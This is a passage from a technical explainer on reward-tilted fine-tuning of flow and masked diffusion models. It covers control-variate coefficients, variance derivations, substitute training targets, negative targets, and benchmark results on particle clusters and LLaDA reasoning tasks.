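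If the step has size zero, all the weights are 1 and the new network should copy the frozen one. With c = 1 the gradient is f − b_a, which contains no noise, whereas with c = 0 it is f − T, so the network has to relearn the current model from samples, with all the noise of ordinary training.

A program also needs a loss with this gradient. Potaptchik and colleagues use

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\,c\,(f - b_a) + (w - c)\,\big(\mathrm{sg}[f] - T\big)\Big\|^2,$$

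where sg, for stop-gradient, tells the program to treat that copy of f as a constant when it differentiates. The method is "implicit" because the network's current guess appears in its own target. Leaving out the stop-gradient would change the answer. At c = 0, for instance, the loss would become w²‖f − T‖², and the network would learn tilt a + 2h instead of a + h. With the stop-gradient, the gradient of the loss is 2c times g_c, so c cannot be zero. Potaptchik and colleagues give a second loss that works for every c. It has no stop-gradient and divides the squared length by w.

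In the two-sample example from the previous section, with targets −1 and +1, the correct output at h = 2 is 0.76. At that output, the plain weighted gradient is +1.76 for one sample and −1.76 for the other. The frozen model's output is 0, so the control variate adds −c to the first gradient and +c to the second. With c = 1 the gradients are +0.76 and −0.76, which leaves 19 per cent of the variance. With c = 1.76 both gradients are zero. This exact cancellation depends on having only two possible targets, which makes the noise an exact multiple of T − b_a.

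### Why c = 1 helps when steps are small

Potaptchik and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small h, the gradient of weighted flow matching has at least as much variance as that of Implicit Tilt Matching. Their proof splits the variance into the part that arises at a given input and the part that comes from differences between inputs:

$$\mathrm{Var}(g_c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(g_c \mid x_t)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[g_c \mid x_t]\big).$$

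This is the law of total variance. The last term does not depend on c, because the conditional mean doesn't. In the other term, f and b_a are constants once x_t is given, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(g_c \mid x_t) = \mathrm{Var}\big(w(f - T) + cT \mid x_t\big).$$

For a small step the weight is 1 plus a term of order h. Substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(g_c \mid x_t) = (1-c)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(T \mid x_t) + O(h).$$

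Setting c = 0 leaves the whole variance of the target, while setting c = 1 leaves only the O(h) term. The target's average variance is positive because noised inputs do not determine the target, so c = 1 gives lower variance once h is small enough. The proof needs only the O(h) bound, but the variance at c = 1 is in fact of order h², because the noise comes from (w − 1)(f − T). Chen and colleagues prove a matching result for masked language models.

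The abstract of the Tilt Matching paper claims strictly lower variance than flow matching but omits the condition that h be small. When h is not small, c = 1 can make the variance much higher.

The noise in T matters more when training toward a small tilt than when training a network from scratch. *On Variance Reduction in Learning Mean Flows* (2026) cites an argument by Bertrand and colleagues that this noise is negligible in ordinary flow matching, and its own analysis supports this. There, the network has a lot to learn from each sample. A small tilt moves the correct output by only about h times the covariance of the target and the reward, so the shift shrinks with h, while the noise at c = 0 does not.

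Suppose one coordinate of the target has a correlation of 0.1 with the reward, and hσ = 0.01, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward given x_t. The correct output then moves by a thousandth of the target's standard deviation. With c = 0, it takes about a million samples at similar inputs to reduce the noise in their average to the size of this shift. With c = 1 and a reward centred on zero, it takes about a hundred, and this number stays about the same as h goes to zero because the shift and the noise shrink in proportion. Without a control variate, a method that takes many tiny steps would therefore need far more samples.

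### The best coefficient

For larger steps it pays to choose c with more care. Potaptchik and colleagues derive two optimal coefficients, which minimise different things. The coefficient that minimises the variance of the gradient, for samples drawn from p_a, is

$$c_{\text{grad}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\langle T - b_{a+h},\, T - b_a\rangle \mid x_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|T - b_a\|^2 \mid x_t\big]}.$$

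This coefficient is again the covariance divided by the variance, evaluated at the correct output. By construction, it is never worse than c = 0 at any step size.

The other coefficient belongs to the loss without the stop-gradient. That loss is a weighted regression on a substitute target, T_c = T − (c/w)(T − b_a), and the coefficient

$$c_{\text{target}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\langle T - b_a,\, T - b_{a+h}\rangle \mid x_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[w^{-1}\|T - b_a\|^2 \mid x_t\big]}$$

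minimises the variance of T_c under the next tilt, p_{a+h}. The numerator can be simplified. Since T − b_a averages to zero, replacing b_{a+h} by b_a makes no difference, and the numerator is just the mean of ‖T − b_a‖². So c_target is a harmonic mean of the weights, in which samples with large target errors count for more.

c_target is useful in practice because it also minimises the loss, so a program can give the network a second output for c and train both outputs on the same loss. Potaptchik and colleagues prove that this loss splits into one term that depends only on f and another that depends only on c, so a poor c cannot move f away from b_{a+h}. However, c_grad is the coefficient that matters for the noise in training. Both formulas give 1.76 in the two-sample example, but in general they differ.

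### How much noise is left

The formulas do not show directly how much a control variate can achieve. Potaptchik and colleagues do not work out an example, but there is a simple case that follows from c_grad in a few lines. Suppose the reward and the target are independent given x_t. The step then leaves the correct output at this input unchanged, so f = b_a and the gradient is

$$g_c = -(w - c)\,(T - b_a).$$

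By independence its variance is E[(w − c)² | x_t] times the variance of the target. The best c is therefore the mean weight, E[w | x_t], and the share of the plain weighted variance that remains is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w \mid x_t)}{\mathbb{E}[w^2 \mid x_t]} = 1 - \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[w \mid x_t]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2 \mid x_t]} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{n},$$

where ESS/n is the large-sample value for clean samples that share the input x_t. If their rewards are normally distributed, the share is 1 − e^{−h²σ²}.

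One might expect a control variate to do better when the target does depend on the reward. Suppose instead that the target is a single number that rises in proportion to the reward, and that both are normal given x_t. The best coefficient is again E[w | x_t], but the remaining share is

$$1 - \frac{e^{-h^2\sigma^2}}{1 + h^2\sigma^2}.$$

| hσ | Variance left, target unrelated to the reward | Variance left, target proportional to the reward |
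|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 38% |
| 1 | 63% | 82% |
| 2 | 98% | 99.6% |

In both cases the gain vanishes as the step grows. The middle column is likely the better guide for an image model, because the reward probably depends on only a few of the many directions in which the target can vary.

If we divide each gradient by the mean weight and measure its variance in units of the target's own variance, ordinary unweighted training has a variance of 1. When reward and target are independent, plain weighting has a variance of M, the second-moment ratio of the weights at that input, and the best control variate reduces it to M − 1. When reward and target are proportional, the best control variate also reduces the variance by exactly 1. This explains the pattern, because in both cases the control variate removes only as much variance as ordinary training has. That is nearly all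 of the variance when M is 1.01, but at hσ = 3 in the independent case, it reduces the variance only from 8,103 to 8,102.

In the independent case with normal rewards, the harmonic mean c_target reduces the gradient variance somewhat less than the mean weight does. It is smaller than the mean weight by a factor of e^{h²σ²}, and at hσ = 1 it leaves 78 per cent of the variance, compared with 63 per cent for the mean weight.

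Pass-or-fail rewards are easier to handle, because M is bounded however large the step. If a fraction s of the clean samples for an input succeed, M never exceeds 1/s, so the best coefficient leaves at most 1 − s of the variance. For inputs where nine out of ten completions would pass, this is at most 10 per cent.

But c has to grow with the weights to achieve this. Chen and colleagues used c = 1 in their Countdown runs. At a step of 6, with a success rate of 17 per cent and a target unrelated to the reward, c = 1 would leave 99.5 per cent of the variance, while setting c to the mean weight, about 69, would leave 83 per cent. For a masked language model, these figures apply to the gradient with respect to the network's raw outputs, before it converts them to probabilities.

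### Where the reward has its zero

Adding a constant to every reward rescales all the weights. The tilt stays the same, but c = 1 may become a better or worse choice. Take hσ = 1, with normal rewards that are independent of the target given x_t. If μ is the mean of hr, then c = 1 leaves

$$1 - 2e^{-\mu - 3/2} + e^{-2\mu - 2}$$

of the variance. When μ = 3, this is 98 per cent. The typical weight is then far above 1, and the correction is too small to matter. When μ = −3, the expression is about 47, so the supposed improvement multiplies the variance by 47. Typical weights are then close to zero. Plain weighted gradients are small too, but c = 1 adds the full noise of T − b_a to each of them.

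Centring the reward fixes the problem in both cases. When μ = 0, setting c = 1 leaves 69 per cent of the variance, close to the optimum of 63 per cent. Choosing the constant so that the mean weight is exactly 1 gives the optimum.

In the independent case, c = 1 is harmful whenever the mean weight given x_t is below one half, since 1 is then more than twice the best coefficient. Rewards that are always negative, such as log-probabilities, can easily make the mean weight this small. With rewards around −100, a step of h = 0.01 is too large for c = 1, even if the rewards hardly vary. The small-step theorem still holds for such rewards, but how small h must be depends on an arbitrary constant.

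Centring helps most when steps are small. At hσ = 0.1, the best coefficient leaves 1 per cent of the variance, but c = 1 leaves 90 per cent if the mean of hr is 3.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Newton Matching for Generative Modeling*, make the connection with baselines explicit. They show that the coefficient in Implicit Tilt Matching corresponds to a reward baseline of B = (1/h) log c. To see why, divide the gradient by c:

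$$\frac{g_c}{c} = (f - b_a) + \big(e^{h(r - B)} - 1\big)(f - T).$$

This is the c = 1 gradient for the reward r − B. Changing c therefore has the same effect as subtracting a baseline from the reward, apart from a factor. If c is constant, the learning rate can absorb that factor. If c depends on x_t, the factor changes how much each input counts in training but not the correct output for that input.

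### A coefficient for each input

Letting c vary with the input can greatly reduce the noise in the gradient, especially when x_t is nearly clean and almost determines the weight. If c is the mean weight given x_t, then w − c is close to zero at such inputs, and the gradient has almost no noise, however strong the tilt. A constant c cannot do this. With centred normal rewards and hσ = 1 across the whole batch, c = 1 leaves 69 per cent of the noise on average for nearly clean inputs.

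A small network can learn E[w | x_t] by training to predict w from x_t with squared error. This quantity is also the denominator of the conditional Esscher identity, where it was hard to estimate. Here an inaccurate estimate only adds some variance, because the answer is correct for any c(x_t).

The coefficient c must not depend on the clean sample. If c equals the sample's own weight, the gradient becomes w(f − b_a), which has no target noise but vanishes at the old model, so the network learns nothing. Setting c to the average weight of a batch that includes the sample causes a weaker form of the same bias. Leaving the sample's own weight out of the average removes it.

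### When the frozen model is wrong

All of this assumes that b_a is the exact conditional mean of the target for the samples in use. A real network outputs some approximation b̂_a, and the control variate then no longer averages to zero. Setting the expected gradient to zero shows where training ends up:

$$f - b_{a+h} = \frac{c}{\mathbb{E}[w \mid x_t]}\,\big(\hat b_a - b_a\big).$$

The frozen model's error has no effect when c = 0, but it carries over in full to the new network when c = E[w | x_t], the coefficient that minimizes noise in the two cases above. So the choice of c does trade variance against bias, and these errors could add up over a thousand small steps.

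Although the samples come from the frozen model itself, its output may not be the right mean, because many velocity fields can generate the same distribution of finished samples and only one of them equals the conditional mean. Li and colleagues call a model with that field canonical. They point out that much recent work on fine-tuning implicitly treats the current model as canonical, although minimising the usual losses does not keep it so. Their method adds a stage that restores the property after each update. One way to do this is to train the model for a while on its own samples with the ordinary, unweighted loss. The loss in this stage is as noisy as standard flow matching, but it does not carry over the old errors.

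### Experiments on clusters of particles

Potaptchik and colleagues tested Implicit Tilt Matching on Lennard-Jones clusters, a standard benchmark for learned samplers. The particles repel each other strongly at short range and attract each other weakly at longer range, and a gentle pull towards the centre keeps the cluster together. The goal is to sample from the Boltzmann distribution, where an arrangement with energy E has probability proportional to e^{−E}. The base distribution is the same system at a high temperature, where ordinary simulation works well. The reward is the high-temperature energy minus the target energy, so the total tilt needed is exactly 1. The team reached it in steps of h = 0.001, with 800 gradient updates per step, or about 800,000 in total.

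They measured the finished model's ESS as a fraction of the number of samples. The weights in this calculation are ratios of the target density to the model's own density, so a perfect model would score 1.

| Sampler | ESS, 13 particles | Energy distance, 13 particles | Energy distance, 55 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDS | 0.101 | 24.61 | 173.09 |
| iDEM | 0.231 | 30.78 | 93.53 |
| ASBS | not reported | 1.99 | 28.10 |
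| Implicit Tilt Matching | 0.507 | 0.879 | 26.37 |

The energy distance is a Wasserstein distance between the energies of the model's samples and those of reference simulations, so lower is better. An ESS of 0.507 corresponds to a chi-squared divergence of about 0.97 from the model to the target, compared with 3.3 for iDEM and 8.9 for DDS. The ESS cannot detect arrangements that the model never produces, but the energy distance also favors the model. For 55 particles, Potaptchik and colleagues found that the ESS required too much computation, and the model's lead over ASBS was small.

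Later work has improved on these results. *Bridge Matching Sampler* (Blessing, Richter and colleagues, 2026) reports energy distances of 0.53 for 13 particles and 2.36 for 55. It does not compare against Tilt Matching, but both papers list the same figures for ASBS, so the numbers are probably comparable. Instead of importance weights, the method uses the gradient of the energy, which is available for particles but not for a reward such as passing a test. *WASABI* (October 2026) still ranked Bridge Matching Sampler first of the four methods it compared on 13 particles.

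None of these comparisons isolates the control variate, since the samplers differ in many other ways. Potaptchik and colleagues ran two tests that bear on it more directly, both on 13 particles. The first plots the ESS as the tilt increases, for c = 1 and for weighted flow matching. The second plots the final ESS of Implicit Tilt Matching against the step size. The paper gives no numerical values for either plot and does not discuss the results in the text, so it does not quantify the benefit.

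The maze experiment by Chen and colleagues is more informative, because the control variate prevented the collapse at a step of 2.5 but not at 7.5. This agrees with the calculation for graded rewards, in which a control variate removes a fixed amount of noise while the total noise grows rapidly with the step.

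## Replacing the training target without moving the answer

The control variate in the previous section was a correction to the gradient. Programs that train language models usually work with a loss, which compares the network's output with a target. The same correction can be applied to the target, and the network will still learn the tilted distribution if the new target meets one condition.

### The condition

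Suppose training has reached tilt a, and the program draws clean samples from p_a with weights w = e^{hr(x)}. As before, x_t is the noised input, T is the original target, and b_{a+h}(x_t) is the correct output at the next tilt. A random quantity T′ is a conditionally unbiased target if

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[w\,T' \mid x_t] = \mathbb{E}_{p_a}[w\,T \mid x_t]$$

for every input x_t. T′ may depend on the clean sample, its reward and the frozen model, but not on the network in training.

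Weighted regression on T′ has the same minimiser as weighted regression on T. The decomposition derived earlier for Bregman divergences splits the weighted loss at each input into a term that does not depend on f and the term E[w | x_t] D(b_{a+h}‖f). Its derivation uses only the weighted mean of the target, which is the same for T′ and T, so swapping the targets changes the loss by a constant that does not depend on f. The expected gradient is therefore also unchanged at every f. For cross-entropy, −Σ T(v) log f(v), the constant is zero because the loss is linear in the target.

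The argument does not hold for every loss. Suppose the loss is absolute error and T is 1 with weighted probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The best output is the weighted median, which is 0. Replacing T with the constant 0.4 leaves the weighted mean unchanged but moves the best output to 0.4.

The condition also puts no limit on the noise in T′. The ideal target would be b_{a+h}(x_t) itself, which satisfies the condition and has no noise, but that is the unknown answer. A useful target has to come from quantities the program can compute.

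### Mixing the sampled token with a prediction

Discrete Tilt Matching, the method of Chen and colleagues for masked language models, builds such a target from the frozen model's predictions. Take one hidden position i. The original target is one-hot, with a 1 at the token x^i that the sampled text has there. Let b_a(v) be the probability that the frozen model gives to token v at that position. The new target is

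$$T_c(v) = \frac{c\,b_a(v) + (w - c)\,\mathbf{1}\{x^i = v\}}{w}.$$

This is the substitute target from the previous section, written for tokens. Its entries always sum to one, because c + (w − c) = w. If w is at least c, the target is a mixture that puts weight c/w on the frozen model's prediction and the rest on the sampled token. It is close to one-hot when the sample's reward is high, and it equals the frozen model's prediction when w = c.

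The condition takes three lines to check:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[w\,T_c(v) \mid x_t] &= \mathbb{E}_{p_a}\big[c\,b_a(v) + (w-c)\,\mathbf{1}\{x^i = v\} \,\big|\, x_t\big] \\
&= c\,b_a(v) - c\,\mathbb{E}_{p_a}\big[\mathbf{1}\{x^i = v\} \,\big|\, x_t\big] + \mathbb{E}_{p_a}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}\{x^i = v\} \,\big|\, x_t\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{p_a}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}\{x^i = v\} \,\big|\, x_t\big].
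\end{aligned}$$

In the first line, w cancels against the denominator. The second line requires c and b_a(v) to be fixed once x_t is known, so c must not depend on the hidden tokens. In the third line, the first two terms cancel because b_a(v) is the probability, under p_a, that the hidden token is v. A real network only approximates that probability.

Suppose the hidden token is A or B, with frozen probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Texts with A have reward 0, texts with B have reward 1, and h = log 4, so the weights are 1 and 4. The tilt multiplies the odds of B by 4, which makes the two tokens equally likely. With c = 1, the targets are as follows.

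| Sampled token | Probability under p_a | Weight | One-hot target for B | New target for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

The weighted mean of the one-hot target is 0.2 × 4 × 1 = 0.8, and that of the new target is 0.8 × 1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.8 = 0.8. Dividing either by the mean weight, 1.6, gives the correct answer of 0.5. But the new targets are closer to 0.5, so the gradient at the correct answer has 36 per cent of the variance it has with one-hot targets.

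### Other kinds of unbiasedness

A conditionally unbiased target is an unbiased estimate of the tilted mean only for samples from the next tilt, p_{a+h}, which the program doesn't have. Under p_a, the new target for B averages 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is neither the old probability nor the new one. The weights in the loss correct this average, so a program that used T_c without them would learn 0.32. The quantity wT/E[w | x_t] averages to the tilted mean under p_a and would need no weights in the loss, but computing it requires the conditional mean weight at every input.

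A loss can have an unbiased gradient even when its target has the wrong mean. The stop-gradient loss of Potaptchik and colleagues has no weight in front, and at c = 1 its target is b_a + (w − 1)(T − f). In the example, where f starts at 0.2, the target for B is 0.2 for one sample and 2.6 for the other, with a mean of 0.68. The expected gradient is 0.2 − 0.68 = −0.48, which is the mean weight times the distance to the correct answer, 1.6 × (0.2 − 0.5). The target's mean is too high, and it falls to 0.5 only when f reaches 0.5, so the program has to recompute the target after every update. T_c doesn't involve the current network, so a program could compute it once and store it.

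### The variance result and a slip in its proof

Proposition 3.3 of Chen and colleagues is the counterpart, for masked models, of the small-step result in the previous section: for sufficiently small h, the gradient at c = 0 has at least as much variance as the gradient at c = 1. Let φ(v) be the gradient of log f(v) with respect to the network's parameters, and let μ be the average of φ(v) over the frozen model's predictions. For one hidden token, the gradient of the weighted cross-entropy is, up to sign,

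$$c\,\mu + (w - c)\,\varphi(x^i).$$

At h = 0 every weight is 1, so the gradient is φ(x^i) when c = 0 and μ when c = 1. Only the c = 0 gradient varies with the hidden token, so it has the higher variance, and by continuity this also holds for small steps.

The printed proof has cwμ in place of cμ because one line divides only the second term of T_c by w. The conclusion still holds, because the proof compares the variances at h = 0, where w = 1 and the two expressions are equal. The error matters for larger steps. With the printed target, the entries for the B sample above would sum to 1.75, and the network would learn a probability of 0.42 for B instead of 0.5.

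### From the loss to the finished text

Low loss on hidden tokens is useful only if the finished texts also follow the tilted distribution. Let L(f) be the total loss, with its usual weighting over time and summed over hidden positions, and let f\* be the correct network. Proposition 3.4 states that

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{a+h}\,\|\,p_f) \le \frac{L(f) - L(f^*)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[w]},$$

where p_f is the distribution of texts that the trained network generates. The proof starts by replacing T_c with the correct probabilities, which the condition allows. At each input, the excess loss is then the mean weight times the KL divergence from the network's predictions to the correct ones. Averaging over inputs and dividing by the overall mean weight turns this into an average under the tilted distribution. Added up over time, it equals the KL divergence between two complete unmasking processes, one correct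 and one run by the network. The finished text is only the end of such a process, so its KL divergence cannot be larger.

For texts of a single token the bound is an equality. In the two-token example, leaving the network unchanged would leave a gap of 0.22 nats. For longer texts the bound can be loose, since networks that differ at intermediate stages may still produce similar texts. It is also hard to use as a measurement because L(f\*) is unknown. The bound applies to a process that reveals one token at a time in random order, whereas Chen and colleagues generate two tokens per step and first fill in the positions where the predictions are most confident.

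### Negative targets

Chen and colleagues describe T_c as a point on the probability simplex, which would make it a probability distribution. That isn't always so. The entry for the sampled token is

$$T_c(x^i) = 1 - \frac{c}{w}\,\big(1 - b_a(x^i)\big),$$

which is negative if the frozen model gave that token a probability below 1 − w/c. This can happen only when w is less than c, and then only for tokens that the frozen model considered unlikely enough. With c = 1, it requires a negative reward.

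The rewards that Chen and colleagues chose for Countdown and Sudoku are never negative, so the target is never negative there either. On MATH500, a benchmark of competition mathematics, a wrong answer scores −1 plus up to 0.375 for correct formatting. With their step of h = 1, a wrong answer has a weight between 0.37 and 0.54. The target is negative for any sampled token whose frozen probability is below 0.63 when the weight is 0.37, or below 0.46 when the weight is 0.54.

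The loss is easier to understand in two parts:

$$w\,\mathrm{CE}(T_c, f) = (w - c)\,\big(-\log f(x^i)\big) + c\,\mathrm{CE}(b_a, f),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy. The first part trains on the sampled token with weight w − c. The second, an anchor, pulls the network toward the frozen model. If w is below c, the first part pushes the probability of the sampled token down. Suppose w = 0.37 and the frozen model gave the token a probability of 0.1. The target is then about −1.45, and the loss for this sample falls without limit as f(x^i) goes to zero. The gradient with respect to the token's raw output never drops below about 0.53, so repeated training on the sample would keep pushing.

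On average this does no harm. The condition makes the mean of wT_c(v) equal to the mean weight times the correct probability, which cannot be negative, so the expected loss has a finite minimum in the right place. But the cancellation needs other samples with similar inputs, and a flexible network may never see them. (A flow model with squared error has a milder problem, because its loss cannot fall below zero, whatever the target.)

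Researchers met the same difficulty earlier in learning from complementary labels, which name a class that an example does not belong to. In that setting, unbiased estimates of the ordinary loss contain negative terms, and *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) connects the resulting negative training losses with overfitting. *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (2023) observes that overfitting often starts almost exactly when the training loss turns negative. As a remedy, it wraps each term that could be negative in a function such as the absolute value, which introduces a bias that disappears as the amount of data grows.

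When Discrete Tilt Matching is trained on MATH500, each GPU holds 480 texts, replaces a quarter of them every 50 updates and trains on 72 per update. Each text is therefore used about 30 times, each time with a new mask. That is probably too few times for negative targets to make the loss diverge at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, but Chen and colleagues report no test of this. Keeping c at or below the smallest weight would rule out negative targets but reduce variance less.

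Some methods use negative weights on purpose. In *GeMPO*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model of DNA sequences to raise predicted gene activity, using weights linear in the reward with an adjustable floor. With a floor of zero, the model scored 6.54. Lowering the floor to −0.3 raised the score to 7.45, but at −0.5 it dropped to 5.62 and varied far more. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that negative weights can make the loss unbounded, but prove that the usual ratio still minimises the loss if the mean weight at an input is positive. Discrete Tilt Matching always meets this condition because the anchor adds back the c that the first part subtracts.

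*Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a baseline from the weights and leaves out the anchor. In one version, the weights of the samples for each prompt average 1 and the baseline is 1. If the weights also average 1 at a given input, the expected loss there has no minimum, because its gradient is a constant push from the old probabilities toward the new ones. This gradient matches that of the anchored loss at the start of a round, when the network still equals the frozen model and the anchor's gradient is zero. As the network moves away from the frozen model, the loss has no anchor to stop the push. The method relies on refreshing the samples often, and the push fades over many rounds as the model approaches its target and the weights become equal.

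In their Sudoku experiments with small batches, the model didn't improve at all with plain positive weights, but it did when they subtracted any of the three baselines they tried. They explain that with few samples per prompt, positive weights raise the probability of every sampled answer, good or bad, and lower the probability of answers that the batch missed.

### An inaccurate frozen model

Everything so far assumes that the frozen prediction is exact. If it is b_a + δ, E[wT_c | x_t] gains a term cδ, and the minimiser moves by cδ/E[w | x_t], as in the previous section. If the frozen model in the two-token example gives B a probability of 0.1 when the true value is 0.2, the network learns 0.44 for B instead of 0.5. The entries of δ sum to zero, so the minimiser still sums to one, but a large error could push one of its entries below zero, and the closest the network can get to that entry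 is a probability of zero.

Each round multiplies the previous error by c/E[w | x_t] and adds a new error ε from imperfect training. If c equals the mean weight, earlier errors don't shrink, and the total can reach Nε after N rounds. If the mean weight is twice c, the total never exceeds 2ε. If c = 0, only the latest error remains. Potaptchik and colleagues suggest correcting the drift with importance weights that account for the mismatch between the model's samples and the tilted target, or with a few steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo if the target density is known. Neither is easy for a masked language model, because nobody can compute the exact probability of a whole text.

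On Countdown, the mean weight estimated earlier, about 69, is far above c = 1, so both the inherited errors and the variance reduction are negligible at a typical input. Errors carry over in full only on inputs where the frozen model cannot reach a correct answer, because all the weights there are close to 1.

For a language model, δ reflects the sampling method as well as imperfect training, because the frozen prediction has to match the hidden tokens in the texts that the program samples. Generating two tokens at once ignores the dependence between them, and filling in confident positions first changes which texts the program produces.

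Sudoku is an extreme case because Chen and colleagues generate one solution per puzzle at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable token. The puzzle therefore determines both the solution and its weight, and tilting a distribution with only one possible output changes nothing. Each hidden token has a true probability of 0 or 1, while the frozen model might give it 0.6. With c = 0, a network flexible enough to treat every puzzle separately would learn to repeat the frozen model's answers, right or wrong. With c = 1, it would learn T_c itself. A solution with half its cells correct has a weight of about 12 at h = 2.5, so the target for a sampled token with a frozen probability of 0.6 would still be about 0.97.

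The theory, which tilts each prompt separately, therefore doesn't explain why training on Sudoku works. The gain probably comes from parameters that all puzzles share. Correct solutions have the largest weights and dominate the gradient, and what the network learns from them carries over to puzzles it got wrong.

### Results on a language model

Chen and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct on four tasks, with c = 1 throughout. Their strongest baseline is *SPG* (2025), a reinforcement learning method that uses upper and lower bounds on the log-probability of a text because the exact value is intractable. The table gives accuracy in per cent for answers of up to 256 tokens.

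| Task | Untuned model | SPG | Discrete Tilt Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku (4 × 4) | 27.7 | 94.0 | 99.2 |
| Countdown | 16.8 | 70.7 | 81.3 |
| MATH500 | 32.4 | 40.0 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 77.2 | 86.1 | 81.6 |

With 512 tokens the ranking is the same. On Sudoku, training on eight GPUs also reached a higher reward than SPG in less time.

These figures are for the whole method. They do not isolate the contribution of the substitute target, because Chen and colleagues ran no language model with c = 0. The choice of which tokens to hide in training had a large effect of its own. LLaDA writes in blocks of 32 tokens from left to right, filling each block in any order. Chen and colleagues hide tokens in the same pattern during training, with all earlier blocks visible and all later ones hidden. This does not move the answer, because each input has its own minimiser. On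 Countdown it raised accuracy from 67 to 81 per cent. With tokens hidden at random, the method would have scored below SPG.

Zhu and colleagues' results also suggest that the anchor matters little on Countdown. They reached 80.9 per cent without it, using the same base model and answer length. The comparison is rough, since *GDSD* (2026) calls the evaluation protocols in this literature incompatible. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, a 2026 survey, lists a higher Countdown score of 87.5 for the method BGPO.

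The Sudoku scores depend heavily on the prompt. Chen and colleagues and *SPG* both included three solved puzzles in theirs. When *A Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Framework for Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) trained and tested SPG without examples, SPG scored only about 26 per cent. With the three examples, *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reached about 96 per cent at 512 tokens, which is 3.1 points above SPG but below Discrete Tilt Matching's 99.4 per cent.

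Countdown also provides a small test of diversity. Most of the puzzles that the models solve need only addition and subtraction. Of the puzzles that require multiplication or division, the untuned model solved 1.95 per cent, Discrete Tilt Matching 2.78 per cent and SPG none. Rates this low may reflect only a handful of solved puzzles, so they are weak evidence that Discrete Tilt Matching preserves rare kinds of solution.

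Chen and colleagues suspect that the method does less well on mathematics because better predictions of individual hidden tokens do not add up to coherent long arguments. They point out that accuracy rises with longer answers, from 36.0 to 40.2 per cent on MATH500 and from 81.6 to 83.2 on GSM8K. But the untuned model also improves with length. The gain from training over the untuned model grows from 3.6 to 5.6 points on MATH500 but shrinks from 4.4 to 3.4 on GSM8K, so the evidence is mixed. The mathematics runs also used smaller steps and were the only language-model runs in which targets could be negative, and no published experiment separates these possible causes.

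## Many small tilts in place of one large tilt

Control variates and substitute targets both work best when the step is small. A developer can keep every step small by dividing the total tilt λ into m rounds of size h = λ/m. In each round the program draws fresh samples from the current model, weights them by e^{hr(x)}, and trains the next round's starting model on them. The exponents add, so m rounds of exact training end at p_λ, just as a single step of size λ would.

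The amount of noise is very different, though. For a step from tilt a to tilt a + h, the second-moment ratio of the weights is

$$M_a(h) = e^{K(a+2h) - 2K(a+h) + K(a)}.$$

For normally distributed rewards this is e^{h²σ²} at every a. If λσ = 4, the ratio for a single step is e^16, so about 8.9 million base samples carry as much information as one sample from p_λ. Four steps with hσ = 1 have a ratio of 2.72 each, so at the same accuracy per step they need about 11 samples in total. Fewer samples are needed because each step draws fresh ones from the current model. The mean reward under p_λ is four standard deviations above the base mean, and only one base sample in 32,000 has a reward that high. In each of the four steps, the next mean is one standard deviation above the current one, and 16 per cent of the current model's samples exceed it.

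The figure of 11 is too low, because errors from different rounds add up. Suppose f is unrelated to the reward. For example, f might record whether an image has a blue background, while the reward measures sharpness. The tilt should not change the share of blue backgrounds. But each round replaces that share with an estimate from n weighted samples, and the next round starts from that estimate, so the error grows like a random walk. After m rounds, the variance of the error is mM/n times the variance of f. Matching the accuracy of one direct sample from p_λ therefore takes n = mM samples per round, or m²M in all. The best control variate replaces M by M − 1, as in the earlier calculation for a target unrelated to the reward.

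| Steps | hσ | Samples at equal accuracy per step | Samples when errors add up, plain weighting | The same, best control variate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8.9 million | 8.9 million | 8.9 million |
| 2 | 2 | 109 | 218 | 214 |
| 4 | 1 | 11 | 43 | 27 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 10 | 82 | 18 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 100 | 10,016 | 16 |

With plain weighting, the total number of samples needed is smallest at four steps and over 200 times larger at a hundred. With the control variate, adding steps never increases the total, which approaches λ²σ² = 16. For other reward distributions the limit is λ(K′(λ) − K′(0)), the tilt strength times the rise in mean reward.

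### What the calculation leaves out

All of these totals assume that each round starts with exact samples from its intermediate distribution. This assumption can be badly wrong. For the problem that the base model solves once in a million attempts, with λ = 13.8, the limit formula gives about 7 samples, but even seven thousand samples will almost certainly all be failures. All the weights are then equal, so training doesn't change the model, and further rounds don't help until one produces a success. The first success takes a million draws on average, whatever the step size. Small steps help mainly with graded rewards, where the model can always produce slightly better samples.

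Dividing the tilt also requires the network to generalise, so that a model trained on good samples sometimes produces better ones. If the network only memorised each weighted batch, every later batch would consist of copies from the first, and no reward would exceed the best one in that first batch.

Training error also builds up over the rounds, as described earlier. More rounds make it worse only if each adds an error of fixed size. If each round instead covers 95 per cent of its step, the total tilt falls 5 per cent short whatever the number of rounds m. Limited network capacity and shortcuts in sampling probably cause fixed-size errors. With a fixed computing budget, more rounds also mean fewer gradient updates per round.

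### The small-step limit

As h goes to zero, the sequence of models becomes a continuous path, and the path obeys a simple equation. As before, T is the training target and b_a(x_t) is the correct output at tilt a. Differentiating the conditional Esscher identity for a step of size h, with the quotient rule, and setting h = 0 gives

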